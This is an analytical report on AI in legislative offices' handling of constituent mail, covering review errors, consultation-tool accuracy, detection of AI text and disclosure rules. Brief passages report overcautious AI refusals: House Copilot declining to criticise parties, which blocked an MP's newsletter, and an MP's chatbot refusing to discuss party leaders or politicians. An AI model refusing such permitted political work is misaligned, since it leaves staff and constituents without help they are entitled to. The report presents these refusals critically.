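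If these ranges cover the four errors separately, as they seem to, then seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft untouched, and about six more edited it but left the error in. Someone can edit a draft without checking the part that matters, so an office that judged its reviewers by how often they changed drafts would miss these failures.

Suppose the software misstates the member's position in 20 of every 1,000 letters, a figure invented for illustration. If aides caught errors at the doctors' rate, 13 to 15 of those 20 letters would still go out under the member's name. Aides might do better, since anyone who knows the member's position on the transit grant can easily spot a wrong one, though a new intern may not know it.

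Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people relied on automated advice too little or too much (automation bias). Laux traces failures of oversight to a lack of competence and to bad incentives. The new intern lacks competence, and an aide whose boss counts the letters cleared each day has a bad incentive. Laux argues that institutions should design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. A representative's office could do so by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue each month, blocking them from going out, and counting how many its aides catch. The office would learn much more about its oversight from that count than from a policy that a person approves every letter.

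Reviewers can also add information the software doesn't have. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI drafts were generally accurate, and much of the doctors' editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. In a representative's office, an aide could add that the member had met the hospital's managers about the late bus. For some replies, the doctors told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, which took less effort but introduced errors.

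### Time saved in real use

The savings look smaller when professionals use AI drafts in their own work. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 real patient messages, in which staff could start from an AI draft or write their own reply. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts saved about 20 seconds a message, but warns that reviewing them may cancel out the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and didn't consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

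Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. In the analysis, AI drafts ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included inaccurate details. Shryock writes that such drafts often create more editing work than they save. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) lists the time doctors spend editing as a subject for future work, so that conclusion is based on comparing texts rather than timing doctors.

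A letter about a bus grant needs less checking than medical advice, so aides could save more than 7%. Still, an office that halves its drafting time, as Fu's participants did, should check whether its aides still read the incoming letters. If they don't, the office has saved time by giving up human review.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, freelancers sent only about 5% of their AI-drafted applications five minutes or more after the draft appeared, and those who had written better letters before AI spent longer editing. Constituents seem no more diligent, since the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues edited only 23% of AI paragraphs about their own opinions. If aides behave like the freelancers, the weakest writers will spend the least time editing AI drafts, even though they most need someone to check their work.

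### Counting who is for and against

Government departments have tested language models on public consultations, which resemble policy mail except that people respond to a particular proposal. The models are good at telling which side someone is on. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 1,260 comments on a US rule about the food that shops must stock to accept food benefits. Each model's average accuracy in identifying the writer's side was between 93% and 96% on a sample of 150 comments that the researchers had labelled.

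A model that misclassifies 5% of the letters on each side is accurate enough for most tallies. If 700 of 1,000 writers favour a bus grant and 300 oppose it, the model will count 680 in favour and 320 against. Many of the offices in Abernathy's survey didn't consistently record which side people took, so this would be an improvement. But the same error rate badly distorts a lopsided count. If only 20 of the 1,000 writers oppose the grant, the model will count 68 opponents, 49 of whom actually support it.

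The models agreed much less about people's reasons. When they could choose their own labels, all four put a comment under the same theme only 1.4% of the time, even after the researchers grouped similar labels. A fixed list of 17 categories raised this to 30%, but the models still matched the human labels in only 41% to 70% of cases. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement instead of resolving it.

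One commenter, a convenience store worker, warned that fresh food would spoil if the rule set a minimum stock. One model labelled this a burden on small stores and another labelled it inventory waste. Both readings are fair, but a legislator who sees only "small business impact" in the mail report won't learn that the worker was worried about food spoiling.

### Agreement with human coders

The British government's Consult tool proposes a list of themes, which officials revise, and then assigns each response to one or more of them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and another paper with the same title (Incubator for AI, 2025) evaluates it on a much larger consultation about disability benefits. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (Department for Transport, 2025) covers a similar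 tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

All three use a score called F1. It combines the share of a reviewer's themes that the software found with the share of the software's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer finds two themes in a response and the software finds one of them and no others, those shares are 50% and 100%, and F1 is 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

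| Test | Software compared with a person | Two people compared |
|---|---|---|
| Consult on cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (in an earlier evaluation) |
| Consult on disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, reviewers saw its answers | 0.93 | Not comparable |
| Transport tool, people worked separately | 0.75 | Not comparable |

Incubator for AI concludes from the benefits consultation that Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the reviewers started from Consult's answers and corrected them. When two people separately correct the same answers, each person's version will often be closer to the original than to the other's, even if the original was poor. The transport scores suggest how much Consult benefits when reviewers see its answers first, though the two tests used different questions.

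Errors in sorting can also change which theme looks most important. On one Scottish question, Consult's top two themes had 318 and 277 mentions, but reviewers counted 250 and 329, which reversed their order. The evaluation treats this as a small difference because neither theme moved more than one place, but it could matter to a member who had time to answer only one of the two concerns.

Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response in Scotland and 19 seconds on the benefits consultation. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response. The UK government has promised that officials will always review how Consult sorts responses. The Department for Transport considers a formal check of the sorting optional and thinks staff time is better spent reviewing the list of themes and interpreting the results. That makes sense for main themes, since software can't sort a letter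 into a theme missing from the list.

### What happens to rare views

High agreement scores are a poor measure of how well software handles unusual letters, because common themes dominate the average. In the Scottish test, Consult used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of the difference arose because reviewers made mistakes or used "Other" for negative comments that fitted nowhere else. Reviewers later found that most of the supposedly missing themes had been on Consult's original long list but were dropped when it was shortened.

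On the benefits consultation, reviewers found something outside the agreed themes in only 4.5% of responses, and the rate was almost identical for people with and without disabilities. But when the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult ranked themes correctly, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Leaving them out is sensible for finding out what most people said, but it means the test can't show whether Consult handles rare themes well.

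When people and the transport tool worked separately, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes people found. Half of the tool's themes matched none of the people's. Some of those may have been errors, while others may have been points the human readers missed or thought too minor to list.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured the loss of minority views more directly. Eighteen models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and another model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. Opinions with unusual content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups differed by 0.001 to 0.002, so these gaps are small but systematic. The scoring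 model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.48), and newer models may write fairer summaries.

### Twelve letters about the same fault

An average gap of 0.03 sounds harmless, but a summary can represent most opinions well and still leave out the one that matters most. Suppose 1,000 constituents write about disability payments. Twelve of them say they uploaded medical evidence from a phone and the website confirmed that it had arrived, but the agency then stopped their payments for sending nothing. Nobody in the representative's office has heard of this fault. A model sorts the letters by topic:

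| Topic | Letters | Letters that report the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Payments too low | 520 | 0 |
| Delays and stopped payments | 270 | 9 |
| Stressful assessments | 150 | 0 |
| Other | 60 | 3 |

Each letter is under a reasonable heading, but the fault is no longer visible. Even a separate category might not make it visible, because at 1.2% of the mail it would fall well below a 5% cut-off and outside the top three or five issues that many mail reports list.

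An aide who reads 100 letters at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 12 but only a 34% chance of finding two or more, and a single letter looks like one person's bad luck.

A search for anomalies looks for letters that are unlike the rest. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a method called the local outlier factor. Software turns each letter into a list of numbers, so that letters with similar meanings lie close together. It then finds each letter's *k* nearest neighbours and compares how crowded their surroundings are with how crowded the letter's own are:

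outlier score = average density around the neighbours / density around the letter

A letter's density is 1 divided by its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours. If the distance to a neighbour is less than that neighbour's own distance to its *k*-th nearest letter, the larger distance is used. An ordinary letter scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher.

The choice of *k* matters because the 12 letters resemble each other. Suppose they lie 0.2 from one another and 1.0 from the nearest other letters, while an ordinary letter's 20th nearest neighbour is 0.5 away.

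- **With *k* = 5**, all five neighbours of a fault letter are other fault letters. The density is 5 around each of them, so the score is 5 / 5 = 1 and the search misses them.
- **With *k* = 20**, the setting in the paper, a fault letter has 11 neighbours that report the fault and nine that don't. Every distance now counts as 1.0, so the density around a fault letter is 1, while around ordinary letters it is 2. The score is (11 × 1 + 9 × 2) / 20 = 1.45.

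A single eccentric letter 1.0 away from all the others would score 2, which is higher than the 12 would score. But an aide who reads the 100 highest-scoring letters will see all 12 unless more than 88 others score higher. At two minutes each, that takes a little over three hours, and the aide should see a pattern by the third or fourth report of a phone upload.

These distances are invented, and real software might place the 12 letters among other complaints about stopped payments, where the search would miss them. The office could also ask a model to list every letter that describes a government system going wrong. The transport tool does something similar. It extracts rare but relevant themes as "golden insights" and flags chosen kinds of response, such as personal experiences. It found 90% of the rare themes on the reviewers' final lists, but the reviewers built those lists from its suggestions,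 so the figure doesn't show how many rare themes both the tool and the reviewers missed.

One person with a chatbot could have written all 12 letters, so someone still has to call a few of the 12 senders and ask the agency what happened. If the letters are real, they are good evidence that the fault exists, but not of how common it is.

### Compared with an intern's tally

An intern who logged these letters as "disability benefits" would also have left the fault out of the tally, but might have remembered the third letter about a phone and mentioned it to a caseworker. If four interns had shared the mail over a month, each would have seen about three of the letters, and perhaps none would have made the connection.

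AI should therefore make a member better informed where interns logged only the issue, or where the office had more mail than it could read. It can count letters for and against, which many mail reports didn't do. It can also find rare problems if somebody asks for them separately, reads the letters it finds and tells the member what they say. The member will be worse informed if a topic summary replaces an aide who read and discussed the letters, because the office may get a better count but stop hearing about anything that doesn't fit a category.

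A further risk is that offices that buy the same software could all miss the same fault. Suppose the fault turns up in the mail of 20 offices, and an intern in each has a 10% chance of noticing it. If the interns work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 88%. Now suppose that all 20 offices use one system, which has a 50% chance of catching the fault everywhere and otherwise misses it everywhere. Each office is five times as likely to notice the fault, but the chance that at least one does falls to 50%. Having an aide in each office read even a small random sample of the week's letters would recover some of that difference.

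## AI use observed in legislatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of the legislative offices that use AI to sort or answer constituents' mail. The public evidence comes from journalists' interviews, internal memos, members' accounts of their own habits, and software meant to detect AI-written text in official documents. It leaves little doubt that AI use in legislatures is widespread, but most of the evidence concerns speeches and paperwork, not letters.

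### Congress and the states

The fullest account of AI use in Congress is a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal House and Senate policies. The uses of AI they list include sorting constituent mail, writing speeches and drafting amendments.

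The public summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, whose office had filed the amendment, wrote that most staff use AI. Outsiders noticed the mistake because amendments are public. If an aide had left the same words in a letter to a constituent, only the constituent would have seen them.

By August, about half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licences were in use, or nearly seven for each of the 441 House offices if those offices held them all. This figure doesn't measure how often aides used Copilot or whether they used it to draft letters, and it excludes other chatbots. A former senior Republican aide said his office had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, and he described how staff used them as "a free-for-all".

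Most of the people interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. The lack of known cases is poor evidence that staff follow the rules, because violations come to light mainly when aides report a colleague or themselves.

House guidance allows aides to draft a reply to the nurse with a chatbot, but not to enter information that identifies her. An aide who follows it has to remove her name from the email before pasting it in, so the privacy rule incidentally ensures that somebody at least looks at what she wrote. An aide who has never heard of the rule can paste in fifty emails at once without reading them.

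The House's version of Copilot also refuses to criticise parties or politicians. Davies (2026), a senior House of Commons official, describes the same problem at Westminster in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*. Copilot's filters there stopped an MP from writing a newsletter. Such filters could also affect letters. If an aide asks Copilot to explain why the member opposes the other party's transit bill and it declines, the aide has to write the explanation or settle for a letter that thanks the nurse and takes no position.

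Offices differ widely in what they allow. Sydney Broome, press secretary to a Louisiana congressman, told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week, but she won't use it to write anything in her boss's name. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office bars AI from producing final texts and does unannounced spot checks. Another Democratic office has been exploring whether a model can learn from past statements to write in the member's voice. A Republican press secretary discovered that her assistant had been using AI against office policy, so an office can be wrong about its own AI use even when it reports it sincerely.

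The Senate approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for official work in March 2026. *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, a New York Times article carried by the Spokesman-Review, reports that the one-page memo approving them suggested using Copilot for tasks such as drafting and editing documents. The Times couldn't establish how many aides were already using the chatbots. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* adds that earlier permissions, from 2023, had covered only research and non-sensitive data. Each employee could now get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. In 2024, FedScoop had found that some congressional offices were experimenting with such tools but that adoption wasn't widespread. The approval removed an obstacle to adoption, which has probably grown since, but the memo doesn't show how many letters staff have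 drafted with the chatbots.

South Dakota state senators have no full-time staff. Senator Amber Hulse told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including constituent email. Many state legislators used to answer their own mail, so AI may be taking over writing that members, not aides, used to do. Hulse's constituents could still get more of their senator's attention than the nurse gets from her member of Congress, if Hulse reads their emails before the chatbot answers them.

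### An MP on a train

In August 2025, a passenger on a train to London photographed Labour MP Mike Reader's screen and sent the pictures to national newspapers. The pictures showed Reader answering a constituent with ChatGPT open beside his casework software. Reader refused to apologise in *I use AI as an MP*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House. He gets more than 500 emails a week, ranging from charities' template campaigns to complicated legal problems. He says he uses a closed system that doesn't feed data back to the model, and that he has given it his policies and "red lines". He also says a person always checks, edits and personalises the reply.

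PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* includes the views of several MPs. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative, said that answering constituents with ChatGPT "makes a mockery of the role MPs play" and was no more acceptable than using an overseas call centre. Charlotte Nichols, a Labour MP, does not use AI for casework because of data protection law. She also doubted that it would save any time if staff had to check everything. Noah Law, also Labour, uses AI for research and finds that checking its output can make a task take longer.

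The call-centre comparison doesn't fit what the passenger saw, because Reader was working on the reply himself, on a Sunday afternoon. Members of the US House seldom draft replies, and Reader writes that some MPs present letters written by their staff as their own. His constituent probably got more of an MP's attention than most people who receive a letter written without AI. The comparison would fit better if Reader's caseworkers, who normally handle the mail, were sending AI drafts after only a glance, and the only evidence that they don't is his word.

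Nichols's objection is harder to answer. Reader's safeguard is a careful check by a person, but the more careful the check, the less time AI saves. An office under pressure can save time by checking less without its constituents knowing.

Some people who like AI set limits on its use similar to Obese-Jecty's. Luna Mustfa, who advises the MP serving as the UK's AI minister, says in The House's *We work for the AI minister* that the office uses AI to analyse hundreds of written comments on local issues, which staff still read. But the office does not allow AI for personal correspondence, because people who write to their MP expect their MP, "not the office chatbot".

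### The flooded inbox at Westminster

MPs have asked Parliament for help with incoming mail. When Chi Onwurah complained to the Commons about Copilot in November 2025, she described an inbox full of lobbyists' spam and messages from Russian and Chinese bots. According to Hansard, Nick Smith, answering for the commission that runs the House, said she had "a fair beef". He said that nobody had an easy solution and that Copilot was unlikely to be one.

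When the subject came up again in February 2026, the MP asking the question described Copilot as "the only AI that we are allowed to use", according to Hansard. Yet six months earlier, Reader had defended his use of ChatGPT in print and told PoliticsHome that many MPs used such tools every day. Either the restriction is narrower than she thought, or many of her colleagues ignore it.

Parliament's digital staff had already tried to build what Onwurah wanted. Davies describes an AI agent built for one MP to sort incoming email into casework, policy or campaign messages, and everything else. It would forward casework to a caseworker and draft template replies to policy and campaign mail. The agent never went live because it was too costly and complex, and in April 2026 staff were rebuilding it with a cheaper Microsoft tool. Parliament had also paused the full rollout of Copilot while it checked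 whether old file-sharing permissions might expose confidential documents. It hopes to have 1,000 active users by April 2027.

The agent's division of labour is sensible because it protects people who need a caseworker. But it leaves the agent to handle policy mail, where constituents rely most on the reply as evidence. An aide who sees only the agent's drafts will miss a request for help written as a policy complaint, unless the agent flags it.

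MPs' offices have reason to want something like it soon. Davey, who worked for an MP for 18 months, reports in *The Slop Gap* (2026) that MPs' staff surveyed in 2026 estimated they were getting twice as much email as the year before, and 64% were struggling to meet the demands of the job. The survey had 627 responses, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*. EconoTimes, summarising a November 2026 Guardian report, says in *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI. That is a staff estimate, and people are bad at recognising AI text, so the true share could be well above or below half.

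Davey wants the public to accept AI replies to mass campaigns, so that staff have more time for people who need their help. She notes that constituents often complain about generic replies even when they copied and pasted their own message. These constituents lose little under her proposal if software recognises a thousand differently worded emails as one campaign and sends everyone the same approved letter. If it instead writes each of them a personal-sounding reply, the complaints may stop, but only because people wrongly believe that someone gave them personal attention.

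### Mark Sewards's AI double

In August 2025, the Labour MP Mark Sewards became the first British MP to offer constituents an AI version of himself. *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* (Jackson, 2025) describes a cartoon of Sewards that answered spoken questions in his voice and displayed a transcript. Neural Voice, a company that mostly makes voice assistants for customer service and sales calls, built the bot after its co-founder, one of Sewards's constituents, suggested it. Three months after taking office, Sewards had told the BBC that 6,000 pieces of casework had accumulated, more than one person could get through. He presented the bot as an additional way to reach him at any hour and said his team would review every conversation.

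Journalists tried Sewards's bot at once. When The Washington Post asked which issues mattered most to his constituents, the bot replied that it didn't have that information. The Guardian found that it struggled to transcribe a strong Yorkshire accent, although his constituency is in Leeds. News outlets also reported that it declined to discuss the death penalty, Donald Trump, other MPs or the Prime Minister. After PoliticsHome got it to produce some unusual responses, Sewards adjusted it and added safeguards. Reader called it "more of a branding exercise than a helping constituents exercise".

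A newer model would handle the accent better. The refusals are a more lasting problem, because they come from a choice that would tempt any cautious politician. A constituent can't get an account of how her MP has voted from a bot that refuses to discuss his party's leader.

The plan was a better way of listening to constituents than its critics allowed. If staff did review every conversation, the questions reached someone in the office, which not every form email does. There seem to be no published figures on how many constituents used the bot, what staff did with the transcripts, or whether it changed anything Sewards did. It is also unclear what happened to the bot later.

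### Looking for AI text in official documents

Researchers can look for AI use in official documents without relying on people to disclose it. One crude method is to count phrases. ChatGPT is thought to often open parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak", and PoliticsHome found the phrase 601 times in the Commons and Lords in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023 and 131 in that of 2024. But MPs used the phrase long before ChatGPT, and the 2024 election may also have affected the counts, because it closed Parliament for several weeks and brought in hundreds of new members with their own speaking habits.

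Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026) used a more careful method on written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish Parliament. They took 1,400 texts per country written before ChatGPT's release, had a language model summarise each, and had models write full texts from the summaries. They then trained a classifier on the human and AI texts, which covered the same subjects.

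The classifier gives each common word and two-word phrase a weight, which starts at:

(uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) / (uses in AI texts + uses in human texts)

A phrase that occurs 90 times in the AI texts and 30 times in the human ones starts with a weight of 0.5, which is the difference between the two counts (60) divided by their sum (120). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. The classifier labels a new text as AI-written if the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, add up to zero or more. Suvanto and colleagues applied it to whole documents and then to single paragraphs, where they accepted a label only if the total was far from zero.

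In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on every bill and the whole Congressional Record since January 2023. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran it on 600 samples of speech from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, half of them from before ChatGPT's release.

| Texts | Share flagged before ChatGPT | Most recent share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK written statements, judged whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
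| UK written statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, judged whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Senedd speech samples, fully or partly AI | 0% | 27% |
| US Congressional Record documents | Not tested | 25% |

Flagged texts from before ChatGPT are almost certainly false alarms, so the middle column gives a rough false-alarm rate. Pangram flagged none of Allen's 300 pre-ChatGPT samples, so its true rate there is probably below 1%. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most about three of the 43 later samples it flagged.

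The British paragraph figures need more caution. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency*, a summary of the study by Suvanto and colleagues, reports that 243 of about 4,200 Westminster documents dating back to the start of 2021 contained AI-assisted content. If the classifier kept flagging human texts at its 2021 rate, nearly 100 of the 243 were false alarms. Suvanto and colleagues show that a stricter threshold would remove almost all of these, but their main estimates don't use it. The whole-document figures have hardly any false alarms, but the British ones barely moved until 2026, when they jumped to 2.1%, an increase that probably represents fewer than ten documents.

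British written statements also come almost entirely from ministers, whose departments draft them, and civil servants already use Copilot widely. A rise in AI text in these statements is therefore weak evidence about MPs' own offices. The Swedish motions are better evidence because members of parliament submit them, and the share that the classifier flagged as a whole rose in every session. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the documents from both countries for chatbot names and related terms, and found none that disclosed any use of AI.

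In Congress, AI use varied widely by type of text. Pangram classified about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, but 26% of "extensions of remarks", which members submit for the record without delivering them, often to congratulate or commend somebody. Of all the texts these studies examined, extensions are probably the most similar to constituent mail, because they are courteous and routine and carry little political risk. If staff let AI write a quarter of them in the member's name, they may well do the same with letters.

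They may also use AI more for letters, because outsiders can't run private letters through a detector, or less, because the rules on constituents' data apply to letters but not to a tribute to a retiring fire chief. Decker's figures can't show which is true.

Decker found that AI use had made no difference to the number of bills members introduced or to the ideology of substantive legislation. In a comment on the article, the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, objected that AI could be affecting casework or oversight without changing the number of bills. The objection holds for constituent mail, because a member could stop reading it altogether and still introduce as many bills as before.

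### Why nobody can see the letters

Parliaments publish statements, motions and speeches, but a reply goes to one constituent, and the office's copy stays in its correspondence software. Freedom-of-information laws don't help much in obtaining these replies, since neither the American nor the British law covers individual legislators' offices.

Even with access to the replies, researchers would have trouble measuring AI use in them. Classifiers make more mistakes on short texts, and Suvanto and colleagues excluded Swedish motions of fewer than 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. The AI-assisted replies in Fu's experiment were less than a third of that length. Stock letters also make AI use harder to count. If an aide uses ChatGPT once to write the office's letter on transit and 5,000 people receive it, a researcher could correctly report either one AI-drafted text or 5,000 AI-drafted replies.

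Reader was apparently working on his letter himself, but even a perfect detector couldn't distinguish it from one that software had sent without anyone reading the constituent's email.

Constituents could supply some of the missing information. The British charity mySociety runs WriteToThem, a website for writing to representatives. Its *New report* (2025) describes an analysis of 5,400 messages from the third quarter of 2025, which used surveys and anonymised summaries to identify what people wrote about. Campaigning dominated the messages to MPs, while casework was more common in those to local councillors. A service like this could also ask users to share the replies they receive, which would give researchers a sample of letters from many offices, though only the offices know which emails someone read.

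No public count of AI-drafted replies exists for any legislature covered here. No one appears to have compared an office before and after it adopted AI to see whether staff read more or less of the mail, whether casework turned out differently, or whether constituents' views had more or less effect on the member's votes. Casework would be the easiest place to start, using agency logs like those Judge-Lord and colleagues obtained.

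Such a comparison requires knowing when each office began using AI, and offices may not be able to say. Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026) reproduces an answer from Nick Smith about the Commons officials who help MPs draft bills. Smith said they have access to Copilot, but "No record is kept of whether or when Copilot is used." If MPs' own offices don't keep records either, researchers will struggle to reconstruct what those offices' mail was like before AI.

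## Disclosure rules compared

Constituents can't see how a representative's office handles its mail, so they depend on what the office tells them. Legislatures have written AI rules mostly to protect data and keep staff in charge of decisions. None of the rules below clearly requires representatives to tell constituents that AI drafted the reply they received, or that nobody read their email.

### What the rules require

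The US House has had an AI policy since September 2024, according to the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). The full text isn't public, but The Spokesman-Review reports on it through POPVOX Foundation, which has reviewed it. Staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decision. They need a manager's approval to generate constituent correspondence with AI, and they may not use constituents' personal information in AI-assisted casework. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that constituent information still could not be used with chatbots in August 2026.

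By that account, a manager could perhaps approve AI correspondence once for the whole office, without ever reading a letter. The nurse wouldn't hear about the approval either way.

The House was already using AI for letters before it had the policy. A list that the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) prepared for a hearing that January includes "AI-generated constituent correspondence" among current uses. In its report on the next few months, the Committee on House Administration (2024) noted that the standards for official communications didn't require members to disclose AI-generated information. The commission in charge of the standards had approved a review of them, but no outcome appears to be public.

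The Senate's policy is also unpublished. Since October 2025 it has separated tools for non-sensitive data from tools for official Senate data, according to FedScoop. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the March 2026 memo that approved three chatbots for official data. The memo covers licences and security and refers staff to the Senate's and their own office's policies, but it contains nothing about telling recipients that AI drafted a letter.

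Offices that want a written policy can adapt POPVOX Foundation's template, *Generative AI Use Policy*. It bars staff from replacing human judgement with AI on policy positions, casework or the final edit of anything public, and from giving AI private email correspondence or constituents' case details. The template has no clause about telling constituents when AI is used, and its advice to edit AI text "to reflect office voice" would make the AI harder to notice.

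The ban on putting private correspondence into a chatbot could still do more for the nurse than a label would. An aide who obeys it can ask the chatbot for a general letter on transit, but has to read her email and add the number 14 route and the time her shift ends by hand. A specific reply would then remain good evidence that somebody read her email. She loses that evidence once an office lets software work from constituents' emails, which is easier to justify when the software is cleared for official data.

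The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, has issued guidelines on AI, but it can only advise its members. It also offers a framework for parliaments to rate their own use of AI on six levels (De Vrieze, *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*). In Britain, no law required anyone to label AI-generated content as of March 2026, according to RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026).

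Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a legal duty. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to label it. People also have to be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, so a chatbot on a German MP's website would have to be recognisable as AI. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, describes draft guidelines on these duties and a voluntary labelling code due in June 2026, two months before the duties were due to apply. A letter to one constituent probably doesn't count as text published to inform the public, and an MP's newsletter is exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

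California's SB 896 is stricter about letters, but it applies to state agencies, not legislators. An agency that uses generative AI to write to someone about services or benefits has to put a notice at the top of the message and explain how to reach a human employee. If the nurse lived in California, her state senator could send her an AI-written email about her disability benefits without the notice that a state agency would have to include.

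In Congress, the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Text would need a disclosure only if no human had reviewed it before publication, according to the Office of Congressman Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. A June 2026 tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) didn't list the bill among enacted laws.

Both the EU exception and the American bill depend on human review, but a person can review a draft without opening the email it answers. If similar rules covered constituent mail, the nurse could infer from an unlabelled reply that somebody had reviewed it, but she wouldn't know whether anyone had read her email.

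### Five possible norms

An office could say nothing about AI, label every reply in general terms, or state how much of it AI wrote. It could also name the person who read the letter and the person responsible for the reply, or publish figures on how it handles all its mail.

| Norm | What the nurse learns about reading | Cost in trust | Can anyone check it? | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
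| No disclosure | Nothing | None, unless someone exposes the AI use | There is no statement to check | Unnecessary |
| "We used AI to draft this reply" | Nothing | Likely loss, even for offices that read everything | Partly, from software records | Put it on every letter, whoever wrote it |
| "AI wrote about 70% of this reply" | Almost nothing | Probably larger for higher shares | Partly, by comparing draft and letter | Reword sentences without opening her email |
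| "Tom Pearce read your email" | That a named person read it, if true | Untested | Only with some effort | Print it on replies to unread emails |
| "Staff read 30% of our mail last quarter" | How likely it is that someone read hers | Untested, but not tied to any one letter | Yes, against a sample of records | Count every opened email as read |

Where the law doesn't require politicians to disclose their use of AI, they mostly don't. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, emails and social media posts of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. An AI detector flagged about 900 (7.5%) of the 12,206 text samples from campaign websites, but the researchers found only one site that disclosed AI-generated content. None of the 505 posts they reviewed with apparently AI-generated images disclosed the use of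 AI.

Few of these candidates were breaking the law, since state laws on AI in elections mostly cover "materially deceptive" content. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall link between such laws and how much candidates used AI. Candidates for federal office used it modestly less where a law applied, though the researchers caution that the law may not be the reason. Requiring candidates to disclose deceptive content doesn't seem to have led them to disclose their other uses of AI.

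A constituent who sees a general AI label learns that AI drafted the reply, but not whether anyone in the office read the email. One office might have an aide read every email before correcting the AI draft, while another sends AI drafts that nobody has checked, and both could truthfully use the same label. A third office that answers unread emails with a stock letter from 2015 needs no label, though it gives constituents no more attention than the second.

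Lobel (2024) argues in *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?* that whether people need to know about AI depends on what the knowledge is for. The purposes Lobel lists include dignity, control, trust and authenticity. A general label is useful to the nurse if she wants to know about authorship because she thinks a person should write her representative's letters, but it doesn't show whether anyone paid attention to her.

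The label may also reduce trust in established offices more than in new ones. Lobel cites an experiment in which people trusted automated advice less when it replaced a human adviser than when it had been there from the start. Constituents might react the same way to an office that announces a switch from aides to AI.

A label that states how much of a reply AI wrote does not show whether an aide read the constituent's email or checked the draft. In the experiment with people playing legislative aides, replies written from full AI drafts averaged 88 words. An aide could lower the stated AI share of such a reply by ten percentage points by replacing nine words, without having read the email. A conscientious aide who read the email twice and found nothing wrong with the draft would report a higher AI share than the aide who replaced nine words.

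The Committee on House Administration used a better format in a footnote to its own report, which states who did what at each stage: people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool helped with clarity midway, and "Subsequent reviews and approvals were human." In a letter to the nurse, the same note would leave out the stage she cares about, the reading of her email, because a report doesn't begin with a message that someone has to read.

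A reading statement would include it:

> Tom Pearce read your email on 4 March and checked this reply, which AI helped draft. The member has approved the paragraph on the transit grant and will answer questions about it.

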